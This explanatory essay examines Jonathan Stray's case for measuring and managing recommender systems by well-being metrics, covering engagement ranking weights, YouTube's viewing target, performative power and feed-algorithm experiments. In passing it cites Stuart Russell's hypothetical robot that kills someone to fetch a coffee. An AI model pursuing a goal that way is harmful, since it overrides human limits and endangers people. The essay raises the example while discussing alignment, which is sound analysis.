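# Monitoring and managing society-scale optimising systems by quantitative metrics

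## The claim and the terms it uses

Recommender systems are programs that select and order items for each user, such as posts in a social media feed, the next video on a video site or the top products in an online shop. The companies that run these systems continually adjust them to increase some number, often clicks or hours watched. The largest systems reach billions of people. Monitoring and managing such systems by quantitative metrics means regularly measuring, in numbers, how they affect people and communities, and changing them in response. Governments already keep similar figures on health, income and employment in cities and countries, and in recent decades some have also begun surveying people about how satisfied they are with their lives.

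Jonathan Stray's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a blog post of 15 April 2020, proposed that the builders of these systems take up the same habit. Stray was then a research fellow at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body of roughly a hundred companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups, with Facebook and Google among its funders. He is now a senior scientist at the Center for Human-compatible AI at UC Berkeley, where he works on how AI affects human conflict. Two related texts are his reply to a worried reader, G Gordon Worley III, on LessWrong, a forum where members often discuss the risks of AI, and his journal paper *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, published in November 2020.

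### Optimising systems and the numbers that steer them

An optimising system consists of people and algorithms that together choose actions to raise a number. A supermarket chain is an optimising system if its buyers and its stock-ordering software both work to increase sales per square metre. Such a system is society-scale when its choices affect so many people that they can change outcomes for whole communities, including people who don't use it. For example, a navigation app that sends cars down a formerly quiet street affects the residents whether or not they have the app.

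The system's algorithm needs a goal that a computer can calculate. This is the objective function, a formula that gives each possible output a score. If *a* stands for a possible output and *f*(*a*) for its score, the algorithm searches for the *a* that makes *f*(*a*) largest. For example, a route planner scores every route from home to the station, giving quicker routes higher scores, and shows the one with the highest score. Engineers have many names for such formulas, including reward functions, cost functions and fitness functions. Stray groups them together because each reduces a complicated situation to a single number.

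A metric is a defined quantity that people use to judge how a system or team is doing, such as the share of a railway's trains that arrive on time. An objective function may use the same quantity, but it has to score outputs before anyone has seen them, whereas managers can read a metric after the event. In a feed, it may have to score hundreds or thousands of outputs at a time. It therefore can't measure most of the things worth caring about. For example, no survey can establish how satisfied a user would have been with life after seeing one post rather than another.

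So engineers use proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for something people cannot measure directly or often enough. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019) gives the example of a school authority that uses pupils' test scores to judge which teachers are effective. Similarly, a website that wants to know what people like counts what they click on. Most metrics are proxies, because a measurement rarely captures everything people mean by a value, according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey by Stray, Halevy and colleagues from universities, civil society and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify.

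Engagement is the main proxy used in most recommender systems. In everyday use the word covers clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. Stray and colleagues define it more narrowly as behaviour that users produce in the normal course of using a platform, and that someone thinks correlates with value to the user, the platform or another affected party. Sharing a friend's holiday photograph is engagement, but filling in a questionnaire about the photograph is not, because it falls outside normal use. The correlation with value is an assumption, so the people who chose the signal may be wrong about what it correlates with, or right about the platform's interests and wrong about the user's.

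Monitoring means measuring a system's effects regularly, whether or not anyone changes anything as a result. Managing means changing the system, its objective function or its team's targets in response to the measurements. In a large company these are separate jobs. Stray and colleagues describe seven steps a news recommender's staff might take to make its selection more politically diverse, starting with research on unintended consequences, continuing through a new metric and a product change, and ending with monitoring. This monitoring covers both outputs and outcomes. Staff can check the outputs, here the diversity of the recommended articles, fairly easily and continuously. To check an outcome, such as whether readers have become more tolerant, they have to survey people on something like affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and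 towards the other. The outcome can stay the same or get worse even when the outputs pass the check.

### Why managers' targets count as part of the system

Stray applies the word "optimising" to people working towards targets as well as to software, and much of his argument depends on this wider usage. Companies increasingly manage their staff by numerical targets, such as key performance indicators, and a team that spends its year trying to raise a number is doing manually what an algorithm does by calculation. Stray therefore treats the manager's target and the code's objective function as two ways of putting the same goal into one system. He admits that this is a simplification, since a real platform may contain dozens or hundreds of optimising components, each with its own formula, though a few high-level goals usually govern the main outputs.

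Society-scale optimising systems include people as well as algorithms. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) lists three ways to use a metric. Engineers can add it to the goals on which they train a model. They can track it when deciding which product changes to launch, and prefer the changes that improve it. Or they can apply it when serving content, by adding, removing or reordering items. People make the launch decisions, so an account of the algorithm alone would miss much of the pressure to improve the metric. In a related essay, Vendrov and Nixon likewise count thousands of engineers, machine learning and a large share of the world's computing power as a single optimisation process. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* compares competition between people over a proxy to the optimisation pressure inside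 an AI system, and suggests that the main kinds of difficulty are the same in both.

The wider usage also has a practical reason, which is that it includes responses to a metric that don't involve adjusting an objective function. If a company judged its product managers by how a community is faring, they might decide to drop algorithmic ranking and show posts in chronological order. Anyone who thought only about code would not have considered that change.

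This usage obscures a difference between staff and software, which is that only staff can doubt a target. Stray relies on this difference when he responds to the fear that a machine with a single goal will do terrible things in pursuit of it. He says that people always supervise commercial systems and can change the objective function when they need to. This is broadly true, but if those people are part of the optimising system and the company judges them by the same number, whether they are free to overrule it needs checking in each case.

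### The argument step by step

Stray never numbered his premises. Put together from the post and from his reply to Worley, they run as follows.

1. Large optimising systems exist.
2. They affect society.
3. They are unlikely to be abandoned.
4. Ignorance and inaction are not better than imperfect measurement.
5. At this scale, knowing the effects takes numbers.

The conclusion is that people should monitor and manage these systems by metrics.

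Nobody seriously disputes that the systems exist, but it is harder to show that they affect society. Vendrov and Nixon originally wrote that engagement-driven software was extremely addictive and had side effects including damaged relationships and political radicalisation. In October 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms directly attributable to recommender systems was "quite weak and speculative", though they thought their main argument did not depend on such evidence. Stray's argument can also accommodate some of this doubt, because not knowing what a system does to its billion users is a reason to measure its effects, though a much weaker reason to intervene.

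The premise about abandonment concerns a whole category of technology. Stray allows that there may be good arguments against using a particular system, but finds it hard to see one against the entire class. The premise is partly a forecast of what companies and governments will do, and a critic could accept the forecast and still think they should act differently.

The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, which Stray words cautiously. He writes that there is "little reason to imagine that ignorance and inaction would be better". He leaves it to critics to supply such a reason, without quite showing that measuring and acting are better. Critics might reply that a poor metric creates false confidence, or that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once a company makes it a target (Goodhart's law). Stray concedes that attempts to optimise for happiness by numbers will produce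 mistakes, but answers that doing nothing is also a mistake. Only evidence about the size of each kind of mistake can settle which is worse.

Stray mostly assumes that knowledge at this scale has to be numerical. The reasoning is clear, since nobody can interview a billion people and a shift of a few per cent across a population is invisible from any one life. But Columbia University's *Ethical Principles, OKRs, and KPIs* says that part of the monitoring of platforms "will not be quantitative", because designers cannot foresee everything users will experience and so cannot choose metrics for all of it in advance. Stray himself says that no metric can reveal the details of individual lives and that survey results need to be supplemented with other user research. The premise is most defensible as a claim that numbers are necessary but not sufficient.

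If all five premises are granted, the case for monitoring follows fairly directly. The case for managing also requires the assumption that people usually improve matters when they change a system in response to its metrics. A company could measure a harm very well and still not know which change would reduce it.

### Worley's objection and Stray's reply

Worley objected only to the post's title. He described the body of the post as mostly about the alignment of existing, narrow AI systems, where alignment means getting AI systems to act according to human values. He thought the title implied that picking the right metrics is both necessary and sufficient for building aligned AI, a view he thought few people would accept. A reader who saw only the title might conclude that alignment just means optimising for something good for society, and never learn how many hard problems must be solved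 to get an AI to do what anyone wants. Because the post came from an organisation with influence in industry, he feared that it might encourage companies to take risks, or at least fail to discourage them.

The worry fits Worley's wider outlook. He has written that he thinks fully aligned AI is theoretically impossible, partly because he takes Goodhart's law to apply to any control system. On that view, the best we can hope for is AI "aligned well enough that we don't lose", and a title that seems to promise a solution is wrong in substance as well as tone.

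Stray agreed with most of this. He replied that the right metrics are "nowhere near sufficient" for aligned AI, and that both "right" and "aligned" have very complex meanings here. He had wanted to describe how companies build metrics into working systems in practice, which he thought was a necessary part of the solution but not free of problems. He granted that the title might overpromise. Since large optimising systems are here and likely to stay, he wrote, the question is less whether to try to choose appropriate metrics than "do we care to quantitatively monitor and manage society-scale optimizing systems?"

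The new question makes Stray's position easier to defend. Opponents can no longer object that metrics fall short of alignment, because he has already said so. They have to argue that it would be better not to measure the systems, or that society could do without them. Stray did not try to refute Worley's fear about how companies will hear the message, though, so that objection still stands.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

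Two claims are easily confused. The weak claim is that companies should measure the effects of their optimising systems. The strong claim is that they should optimise for well-being, so that a well-being metric becomes the number the system is designed to raise. A well-being metric is a survey or statistical measure of how well people or communities are doing.

In the post, Stray defends the weak claim and steps back from the strong one. He writes that his argument is "not so much that one should use AI to optimize for well-being"; large-scale optimisation is already happening, he argues, and the choice is whether to evaluate and adjust it. But the post also sets out a five-step process that goes much further. A company selects a well-being metric, finds a proxy for which it can collect data, makes the proxy a performance measure for the team, perhaps writes it into the objective function,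 and keeps re-evaluating the choice. The team therefore has a well-being target even if the metric is never written into code, and if targets are part of the optimising system, as Stray holds, the team is already optimising for well-being. The process is probably best read as conditional advice, since Stray offers it as what the work might look like "done well", for companies that choose to do it.

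The journal paper comes close to making the strong claim. It first suggests that companies may be able to manage harmful side effects by monitoring established well-being metrics. Later, Stray argues that some kind of metric-driven optimisation for community well-being is "not only useful but likely necessary" for any AI system with broad social impacts, because giving each user more control will not be sufficient to secure good outcomes for a community. This reason doesn't show that metrics are necessary. If individual control is insufficient, some collective control is needed, but that could be regulation or a decision not to build the product. Stray himself allows that some situations might require a company to avoid certain features, products or business models altogether. He also notes that there was no public evaluation of the results in his two main cases, changes at Facebook and YouTube.

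He more likely held both views at once than moved from the weaker to the stronger between April and November. The journal received the paper on 7 February, before the post appeared, although he may have revised it before the editors accepted it in October. He probably pressed the weaker view when addressing readers who might find the stronger one alarming.

### Two comparisons to test

Stray expected some readers to be troubled by the idea of managing people's subjective experience by numbers. He told them they were not alone, and recalled the widespread concern when Facebook published a paper on "emotional contagion". He called this kind of work "social engineering at scale". Here the phrase means deliberate attempts to change how a society behaves, not tricking people into revealing their passwords, as it can in computer security. He conceded that such work has all the problems of large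 AI systems as well as "all the problems of public policy interventions", but he did not list either set of problems.

The comparison with AI systems starts from the familiar fear that a machine will take its instructions literally and do damage in the process. Stray borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that kills someone in order to fetch a coffee. A feed may not fail in the same ways, since its staff can watch what it does and rewrite its objective function. Stray thinks that aligning today's narrow systems is much easier than aligning a future machine with general intelligence, because engineers can learn from how existing systems behave in the world. It is unclear how far that advantage extends to effects that are slow or that fall on people who never open the app.

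The public policy question is whether a company that reorders a feed for people's good faces the same difficulties as a government that passes a measure for the same purpose. Citizens disagree about what counts as good, most of the people affected never agreed to the intervention, and its effects are hard to separate from other events. Unlike a government, a company is unelected, and it can change its policy overnight and test the new version on a fraction of its users first. Do these differences make the problems of public policy more or less severe, and does combining those problems with the problems of AI create any that are new to both fields?

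## How an engagement-optimising system decides what people see

A feed that maximises engagement runs on two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, software selects posts whenever someone opens the app, records how the person reacts and uses those records to predict reactions better next time. In the outer loop, the company's staff test changes to the software and keep the ones that raise their team's metric.

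### The inner loop

A large platform may hold billions of posts, far too many to examine for every user. The expert guide *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes how a typical platform first removes posts that break its rules, then uses a quick, rough method to pick candidates that might interest the user. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that Twitter, now X, gathered about 1,500 candidates per request in 2023, about half from accounts the user followed and the rest from elsewhere on the site.

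A machine-learning model then predicts how the user will react to each candidate post. In the notes to its published code, X (2026) describes a model that takes in a user's history of likes, replies and shares. For each candidate, the model estimates the probability of 15 actions, from liking the post to blocking its author. It scores each candidate separately, so a post's score doesn't depend on which other posts are in the pool.

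The system next combines the predictions into one score:

S = Σ *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the predicted probability that the user will take action *k*, and *w*ₖ is the weight the company gives that action. Suppose post A is a photograph of a sunset, with a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment. Post B is a question about a local parking scheme, with a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a comment. If both weights are 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so the sunset comes first. If the company raises the weight on comments to 5 and leaves everything else the same, A scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 and B scores 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19, so the parking question comes first. The posts tie at 0.13 when the weight on comments is 3, and B comes first at any higher weight.

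Engineers can check the predictions against what users later do, but they can't check the weights this way because behavioural data doesn't show how much a comment ought to count. Li and Gao therefore call the weights a judgement by the platform. Some systems use a neural network to produce the score directly, without an explicit weighted sum, but Moehring and colleagues point out that the company must still assign a value to each past behaviour before training the network.

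Because the system adds up its predictions, one kind of reaction can also make up for the lack of another. If a comment counts five times as much as a like, a post with a 0.50 chance of a like and no chance of a comment ties with a post that has a 0.10 chance of a comment and no chance of a like. Li and Gao argue that this benefits posts that link to unreliable news sites, because these posts get a larger share of their engagement from quick likes and reposts. In their data from the 2024 US election, replies made up 33.0 per cent of the engagement with such posts, against 46.4 per cent for posts linking to reliable sites with the same total engagement. They rebuilt Twitter's 2023 ranking in a simulation and found that changing the weights did little to reduce the extra exposure of unreliable sources, and sometimes increased it. A rule that held a post back unless the model predicted enough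 replies and quotes did reduce it, without lowering total engagement. However, the users in this experiment were simulated, and people reply in anger as well as after careful thought, so a platform would need to test the rule on real users before relying on it.

Once every candidate has a score, the system sorts them and makes some adjustments. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that in the code X released in August 2026, posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep only 75 per cent of their score. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author examined the code with the help of AI, calculates that a second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent and a third keeps 43.75 per cent. These adjustments don't necessarily work against engagement, because a feed full of one person's posts may hold a user's attention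 at first but bore them within a month.

Finally, the system records what the user did, and engineers use millions of these records to retrain the model. The model therefore learns mainly from reactions to posts the feed showed. If it underrates a kind of post, few people see those posts, and the error can persist because there is too little data to correct it. X partly compensates by lifting some posts from authors with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in the feed.

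People who write posts also learn which ones get the most engagement. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, reported that posts attracted more engagement the closer they came to breaking the site's rules, even when users said afterwards that they disliked them. He called this a "natural pattern". Moehring and colleagues disagree that it is natural, arguing that the ranking rewards creators for making such posts. Both may be partly right, since a ranking can reward a taste people already had and so lead creators to make more posts that satisfy it.

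### The outer loop

An engineer who wants to give comments a weight of 5 usually has to justify the change with a randomised test. The company gives the new formula to a random group of users, leaves a similar group with the old one, and compares the team's metric between the groups after some days or weeks. If the metric is higher with the new formula, the company can give that formula to everyone, and it becomes the baseline for the next test. Staff can test almost anything this way, including thumbnail size and notification timing.

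YouTube used this method to pursue a target of a billion hours of viewing a day. Its managers set the target in 2012, when daily viewing was around a tenth of that, and gave themselves until the end of 2016 to reach it. Cristos Goodrow, who led much of the engineering work, described the effort in John Doerr's *Measure What Matters* (2018), a book about managing by numerical targets. In 2016, his staff found about 150 changes that increased viewing, some by as little as 0.2 per cent, and they needed nearly all of them. They reached the target that October.

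An increase of 0.2 per cent adds about seven seconds to an hour of viewing, which no viewer would notice. But 150 successive increases of that size would raise the total by about 35 per cent. The loop could add up changes that were each too small to attract attention, so nobody at YouTube needed to find a single brilliant or sinister feature.

Only a very large platform can reliably detect a 0.2 per cent increase in average daily viewing time. If the standard deviation across users is twice the average, a simple test needs about 16 million users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that increase at the usual level of statistical significance. Statistical techniques can reduce that number, but a site with 50,000 visitors still could not distinguish most such improvements from noise.

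Goodrow also described a decision that went against the target. YouTube stopped recommending some lurid, tabloid-style videos, and after three weeks viewing time had fallen by half a per cent. The team kept the change, and within three months viewing had recovered and then increased. This is one anecdote from a manager with reason to be proud of it, but it is some evidence that staff can overrule a number their company judges them by, at least when the loss is small. A team that trusted the three-week result would have brought the videos back. Moehring and colleagues think companies generally reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, which makes them less likely to wait.

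The target itself can change. YouTube switched from counting views to counting hours watched, and later added surveys of viewers' satisfaction. The target changes much less often than the formula, and more senior people usually make the decision.

### What X has published and what it has kept back

Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) describes X as the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code. The company, then called Twitter, first did so on 31 March 2023. It published the weights for each type of engagement separately, because staff adjusted them often and kept them outside the code. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 13.5, and a reply that drew a response from the post's author 75. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* instead gives a reply the weight of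 27 reposts, based on a file that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found in the release. The company edited its file of weights soon after publishing it, which may explain the difference.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, welcomed the weights but thought the rest of the code revealed little. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, he noted that the company had withheld its trained models and its user data, which it couldn't release without violating users' privacy, so outsiders couldn't run the system to find out why a particular post had reached a particular person. They could see that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned that this didn't mean two to four times as many readers. How many people see a post depends on how its first viewers respond,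 and only the company could measure that.

X updated this code in 2025. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to its source in the roughly 615,000 lines. They found 13 places where working code depended on a model, list or setting that X had left out. The code contained 30 ranking weights, all set to zero by default, because X supplied the real values when the system ran and could give different values to different experimental groups. An auditor could therefore see which reactions X predicted, but not how it weighted them. The release also included old code that no longer ran, and an auditor who didn't check for this would have wrongly counted another 36 settings as missing from the current system.

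X published a rebuilt version in January 2026, again without the weights, and finally released them on 13 August. Antipov lists the main ones:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote or send by direct message | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
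| Report the post | −234 |

If we count comments as replies, these weights give the sunset photograph from the earlier example a score of 0.10 and the parking question a score of 0.17. If the model also predicts a one in 2,000 chance that the user will report the parking question, the question's score falls by 0.117 to 0.053, below the photograph's.

Each weight in X's code multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post, rather than the number of people who have already taken it. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so a report needs a large weight to affect the score at all. Some readers divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code the next day to correct this.

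The August release is also incomplete. X withheld the systems that use Grok, its language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, because it feared spammers would learn to evade them, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X supplied artificial data instead of real users' records for people who want to experiment with the model. Some settings still depend on which experimental group a user belongs to.

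Published code also reveals much more about the inner loop than the outer one. X documented one adjustment in detail, an extra 15 points of weight on predicted replies when two people follow each other and the post is original. JOPR describes this as a bet on conversation. But a company can publish every weight without disclosing which metric its staff were trying to raise when they chose them. Moehring and colleagues therefore want platforms to publish the measures they use to judge their product teams, as well as the weights.

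### When a system is society-scale

Both the number of users and their dependence on the same formula matter when judging a system's scale. A thousand newspaper editors influence what a country reads, but they have different tastes and make different mistakes, so some of their errors cancel out. When X changes a weight in its formula, it shifts millions of feeds in the same direction at once, even though each person sees different posts. Politicians, journalists and shopkeepers may then change what they write to suit the new formula, and their work also reaches people who have never used the site.

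Yet reaching people doesn't necessarily mean influencing them. An electricity company's billing software reaches millions of homes and has little effect on how anyone lives. To tell such cases apart, the computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure in *Performative Power* (2022) of how far a platform can change its participants' behaviour:

P = max over *f* in *F* of (1/|*U*|) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))]

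*U* is the group of participants, and *F* is the set of actions the platform could take. For each participant *u*, *z*(*u*) is what the person does now, and *z_f*(*u*) is what the person would do if the platform took action *f*. "Dist" measures how far apart the two are, E takes the average over chance variation, and the sum runs over all participants. Performative power is thus the largest average change in behaviour that the platform could cause with any action in *F*.

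Suppose a video site has 1,000 users, and its largest possible effect is to get 100 of them to watch ten minutes more a day. Measured in viewing time, its performative power is one minute a day. If it could instead make 50 watch ten minutes more and 50 watch ten minutes less, its power would be the same, because performative power averages the size of each user's change, regardless of direction. A randomised test that compared average viewing would find no effect in the second case. Such tests can therefore show that a platform has at least a certain amount of power, but can't rule out that it has more.

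The answer depends on which behaviour the researcher measures and which changes the researcher assumes the platform could make. A site could have great power over what people watch tonight and almost none over how they vote. The measure also describes what a platform could do, even if it never does it, and does not show whether the change would be good for anyone.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured this power for online search in *An Engine Not a Camera* (2024). Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their search results, imitating changes the search company could make. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced clicks on it by roughly two fifths. Google could do far more than swap two links, so its power over clicks is presumably greater. The figure doesn't apply directly to feeds, because people who search have typed in what they want,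 whereas a recommender, as Stray and colleagues note, can suggest things that nobody asked for. Clicks also don't show whether a page changed anyone's mind.

### Hard cases

A company with a chronological feed may still have an outer loop that optimises. The feed itself doesn't seem to optimise, because it has no predictions or weights, and nobody is trying to raise its only score, the time of posting. But if staff chose chronological order because users returned more often, and they now test notifications for the same purpose, the people and software together are still optimising. The users may be optimising too. Moehring and colleagues observe that chronological feeds reward spam-like behaviour, since anyone who posts every ten minutes stays near the top.

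An online shop that ranks its products to increase profit is an optimising system. Stray and colleagues say that direct optimisation for revenue or profit is more developed in online shopping than anywhere else. A purchase is usually better evidence than a click that the customer wanted something, although people do buy on impulse. Whether the shop is society-scale depends on its share of the trade. If a small bookshop moves a novel down its page, the author loses a few sales, but if a marketplace that handles much of a country's retail spending does the same to a product, the factory that makes it can close, which affects people who never shop online.

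A chatbot writes its own output instead of sorting a pool of posts. But it still has both loops if a company trains it on users' ratings and releases the versions that keep people coming back.

A market is harder to classify. It is society-scale because prices affect everyone, and it is full of optimising systems because each firm is trying to raise its own profits. But the market as a whole has no number that its members are jointly trying to raise. Economists can prove that, under ideal conditions, competition leads to an outcome that maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, but nobody chose those weights or can adjust them. A small firm also has very little performative power, since its customers can buy from a competitor. A company that runs a marketplace is an optimising system if it sets the fees, ranks the sellers and tests both to increase sales, and its managers could try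 to raise a different number instead. An ordinary market has no such managers, so a government that dislikes the results has to change them from outside, through taxes or rules.

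## Whether these systems change society: the experiments

Stray's premise that large optimising systems affect society can mean at least three things. The platform claim is that using sites such as Facebook and X at all changes people or communities. The ranking claim is that the order in which a site shows posts makes a difference. The engagement claim is that ranking posts by predicted clicks, likes and replies has effects that some other ranking would not.

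Evidence for one of these claims may have little bearing on the others. Someone who quits Facebook loses not only its ranking but also the neighbourhood group, the birthday reminders and an hour of distraction every evening, so an experiment on quitting can only test the platform claim. If a new ranking made people calmer, the ranking claim would be true, but something other than engagement might have agitated them. Stray's case for managing these systems depends mostly on the ranking claim, because a company's engineers can change the ranking from one week to the next.

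Researchers usually report effect sizes in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ on a scale. An intervention that raises someone's score by 0.1 SD would move them from the middle of a population to ahead of about 54 per cent of the others.

### A voting message and a month without Facebook

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adults a message above their feeds encouraging them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and the faces of friends who had already pressed it. About 600,000 people saw the message without the faces, and a similar number saw no message. Robert Bond and colleagues compared the groups using public voting records in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012). They estimated that the version with faces produced about 340,000 extra votes, or 0.14 per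 cent of the voting-age population. They attributed about 280,000 of these votes to the influence of friends who had seen the message. The version without faces had no detectable effect on turnout.

This is good evidence for the platform claim, because voting matters and public records don't depend on what people remember or admit. It isn't evidence for or against the ranking claim, because Facebook put the message in the same place for everyone who received it and didn't change the order of the posts below it.

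Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested the platform claim more broadly in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They recruited about 1,700 Facebook users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for around $100, and paid a random group of them to do so for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Compared with the rest, those paid to deactivate became less polarised on political issues (0.16 SD), knew less about the news (0.19 SD) and reported slightly higher well-being (0.09 SD). Their feelings towards the other party did not detectably change.

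Allcott and colleagues compared people who had Facebook with people who did not, so their experiment cannot isolate the effect of Facebook's ranking. Their results would look the same if the ranking were harmless and the damage came from arguments with relatives. Writers sometimes use the experiment to support more than it can. *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society* (Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi, 2023), for example, cites it in a passage about the harm done when Facebook changed its ranking in January 2018.

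### The 2020 election studies

Facebook had altered people's feeds for research before, most notoriously in its "emotional contagion" experiment. The most ambitious tests of the ranking claim came during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), by Andrew Guess and colleagues, describes one of these tests. For three months from late September, Meta gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed, while the other participants kept the usual algorithmic one. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, including more political ones. Yet the researchers found no significant effect on affective polarisation,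 issue polarisation or political knowledge.

In a companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the amount of content that about 23,000 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by around a third. This also had no measurable effect on polarisation. In a third experiment, removing reshared posts from people's feeds had no measurable effect on polarisation either.

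The chronological feed experiment is relevant to both the ranking and the engagement claims, because it replaced a ranking based largely on predicted engagement with one that ignores it. The experiment on like-minded sources is relevant only to the ranking claim, because both groups kept an engagement-based feed and Meta changed only one group's exposure to those sources. Together, the experiments are evidence against the idea that a person's feed has a large effect on their political attitudes within three months.

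Meta's actions during the election complicate this conclusion. Around polling day, the company introduced emergency measures, which its staff called "break glass", to limit inflammatory and false posts. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that these measures had changed the algorithm while the experiment was running. They calculated that Facebook users saw at least 24 per cent less news from untrustworthy sources during that period. Readers who assumed the study had tested Facebook's normal algorithm might therefore have been misled.

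Guess and colleagues stood by their experiment in a reply, and noted that they had already cautioned in their paper that results might differ at another time or with another version of the algorithm. Both sides can be right. Meta assigned the feeds at random, so the comparison between the groups was fair. But for more than half of the experiment, the people with the algorithmic feed were using one that Meta had deliberately made calmer, so the comparison can't show what the usual feed would have done. Bagchi and colleagues didn't show that the usual feed polarised anyone either, because they measured how often people viewed news sources, not people's attitudes.

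### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Later researchers have mostly worked without the platforms' help. The platforms then have no say in the design or analysis, though they can still change their algorithms during a study. In the summer of 2023, anyone on X could choose between a chronological and an algorithmic feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

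About 76 per cent of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could run two experiments at once. In one, they switched the algorithm on for people who had not been using it, and in the other they switched it off for people who had.

People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged (0.14 SD) and more conservative in their views on policy and current events (0.12 SD on a combined index) than those who stayed on the chronological feed. About 25 per cent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching the algorithm off did not detectably change any of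 these attitudes. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation or party identification.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. They found that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional media. People who moved to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists. People who left it kept following the accounts they had picked up there, so their chronological feeds still showed posts from those accounts. Party loyalty didn't change, and the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests this is because opinions on current issues change more easily than deeper political identities, which may take much longer than several weeks to shift.

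This is a second reason to be cautious about the 2020 results. Most of Meta's participants had used an algorithmic feed for years before the experiment, so a lack of change after it was removed doesn't prove that it had never affected them. The explanation is plausible but not certain, because the roughly 1,200 participants who had chosen a chronological feed in 2023 may have differed in other ways from those who hadn't, and randomisation within each group can't correct for that. For example, people who prefer a chronological feed may be easier for an algorithm to influence.

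The experiment supports the ranking claim for one platform in one summer. It's less informative about the engagement claim, because the algorithm's conservative tilt could come from what people engage with or from some other part of the formula. The tilt seems to predate Elon Musk's ownership, since Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016.

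### What ranking for engagement selects

A chronological feed also reflects deliberate choices, because users decide whom to follow. If an engagement-based feed contains angrier posts than a chronological one, the algorithm may have exploited a weakness in users, or it may have correctly predicted that they wanted the angrier posts from the accounts they follow. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by asking users what they wanted.

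In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users. A browser extension collected the top ten tweets in each person's algorithmic feed, without showing them, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and rated what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

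The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger (0.47 SD), more partisanship (0.24 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24 SD) than those in the chronological feed. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's selection (0.17 SD). They valued its tweets slightly more overall (0.06 SD), but valued its political tweets less (0.18 SD). In Twitter's own tests, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Time spent therefore seems a poor guide to how much people value the political posts they see.

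Of these studies, this one bears most directly on the engagement claim. It shows what the ranking selected and how readers reacted immediately, but not whether the reactions lasted. Its effect sizes aren't comparable with those in the other experiments, because Milli and colleagues measured them against the spread of ratings in the chronological feed. A tweet that is much angrier than average on that scale may not make its reader much angrier than the average citizen.

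The researchers then built a third feed for each person by ranking the same twenty or so tweets according to whether the person wanted to see more like them. It contained less anger and less partisanship than the algorithm's feed. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided this problem. The feed may also have lacked civil posts from opponents that readers would have welcomed, because there were only about twenty tweets to choose from and half of them had been picked for engagement.

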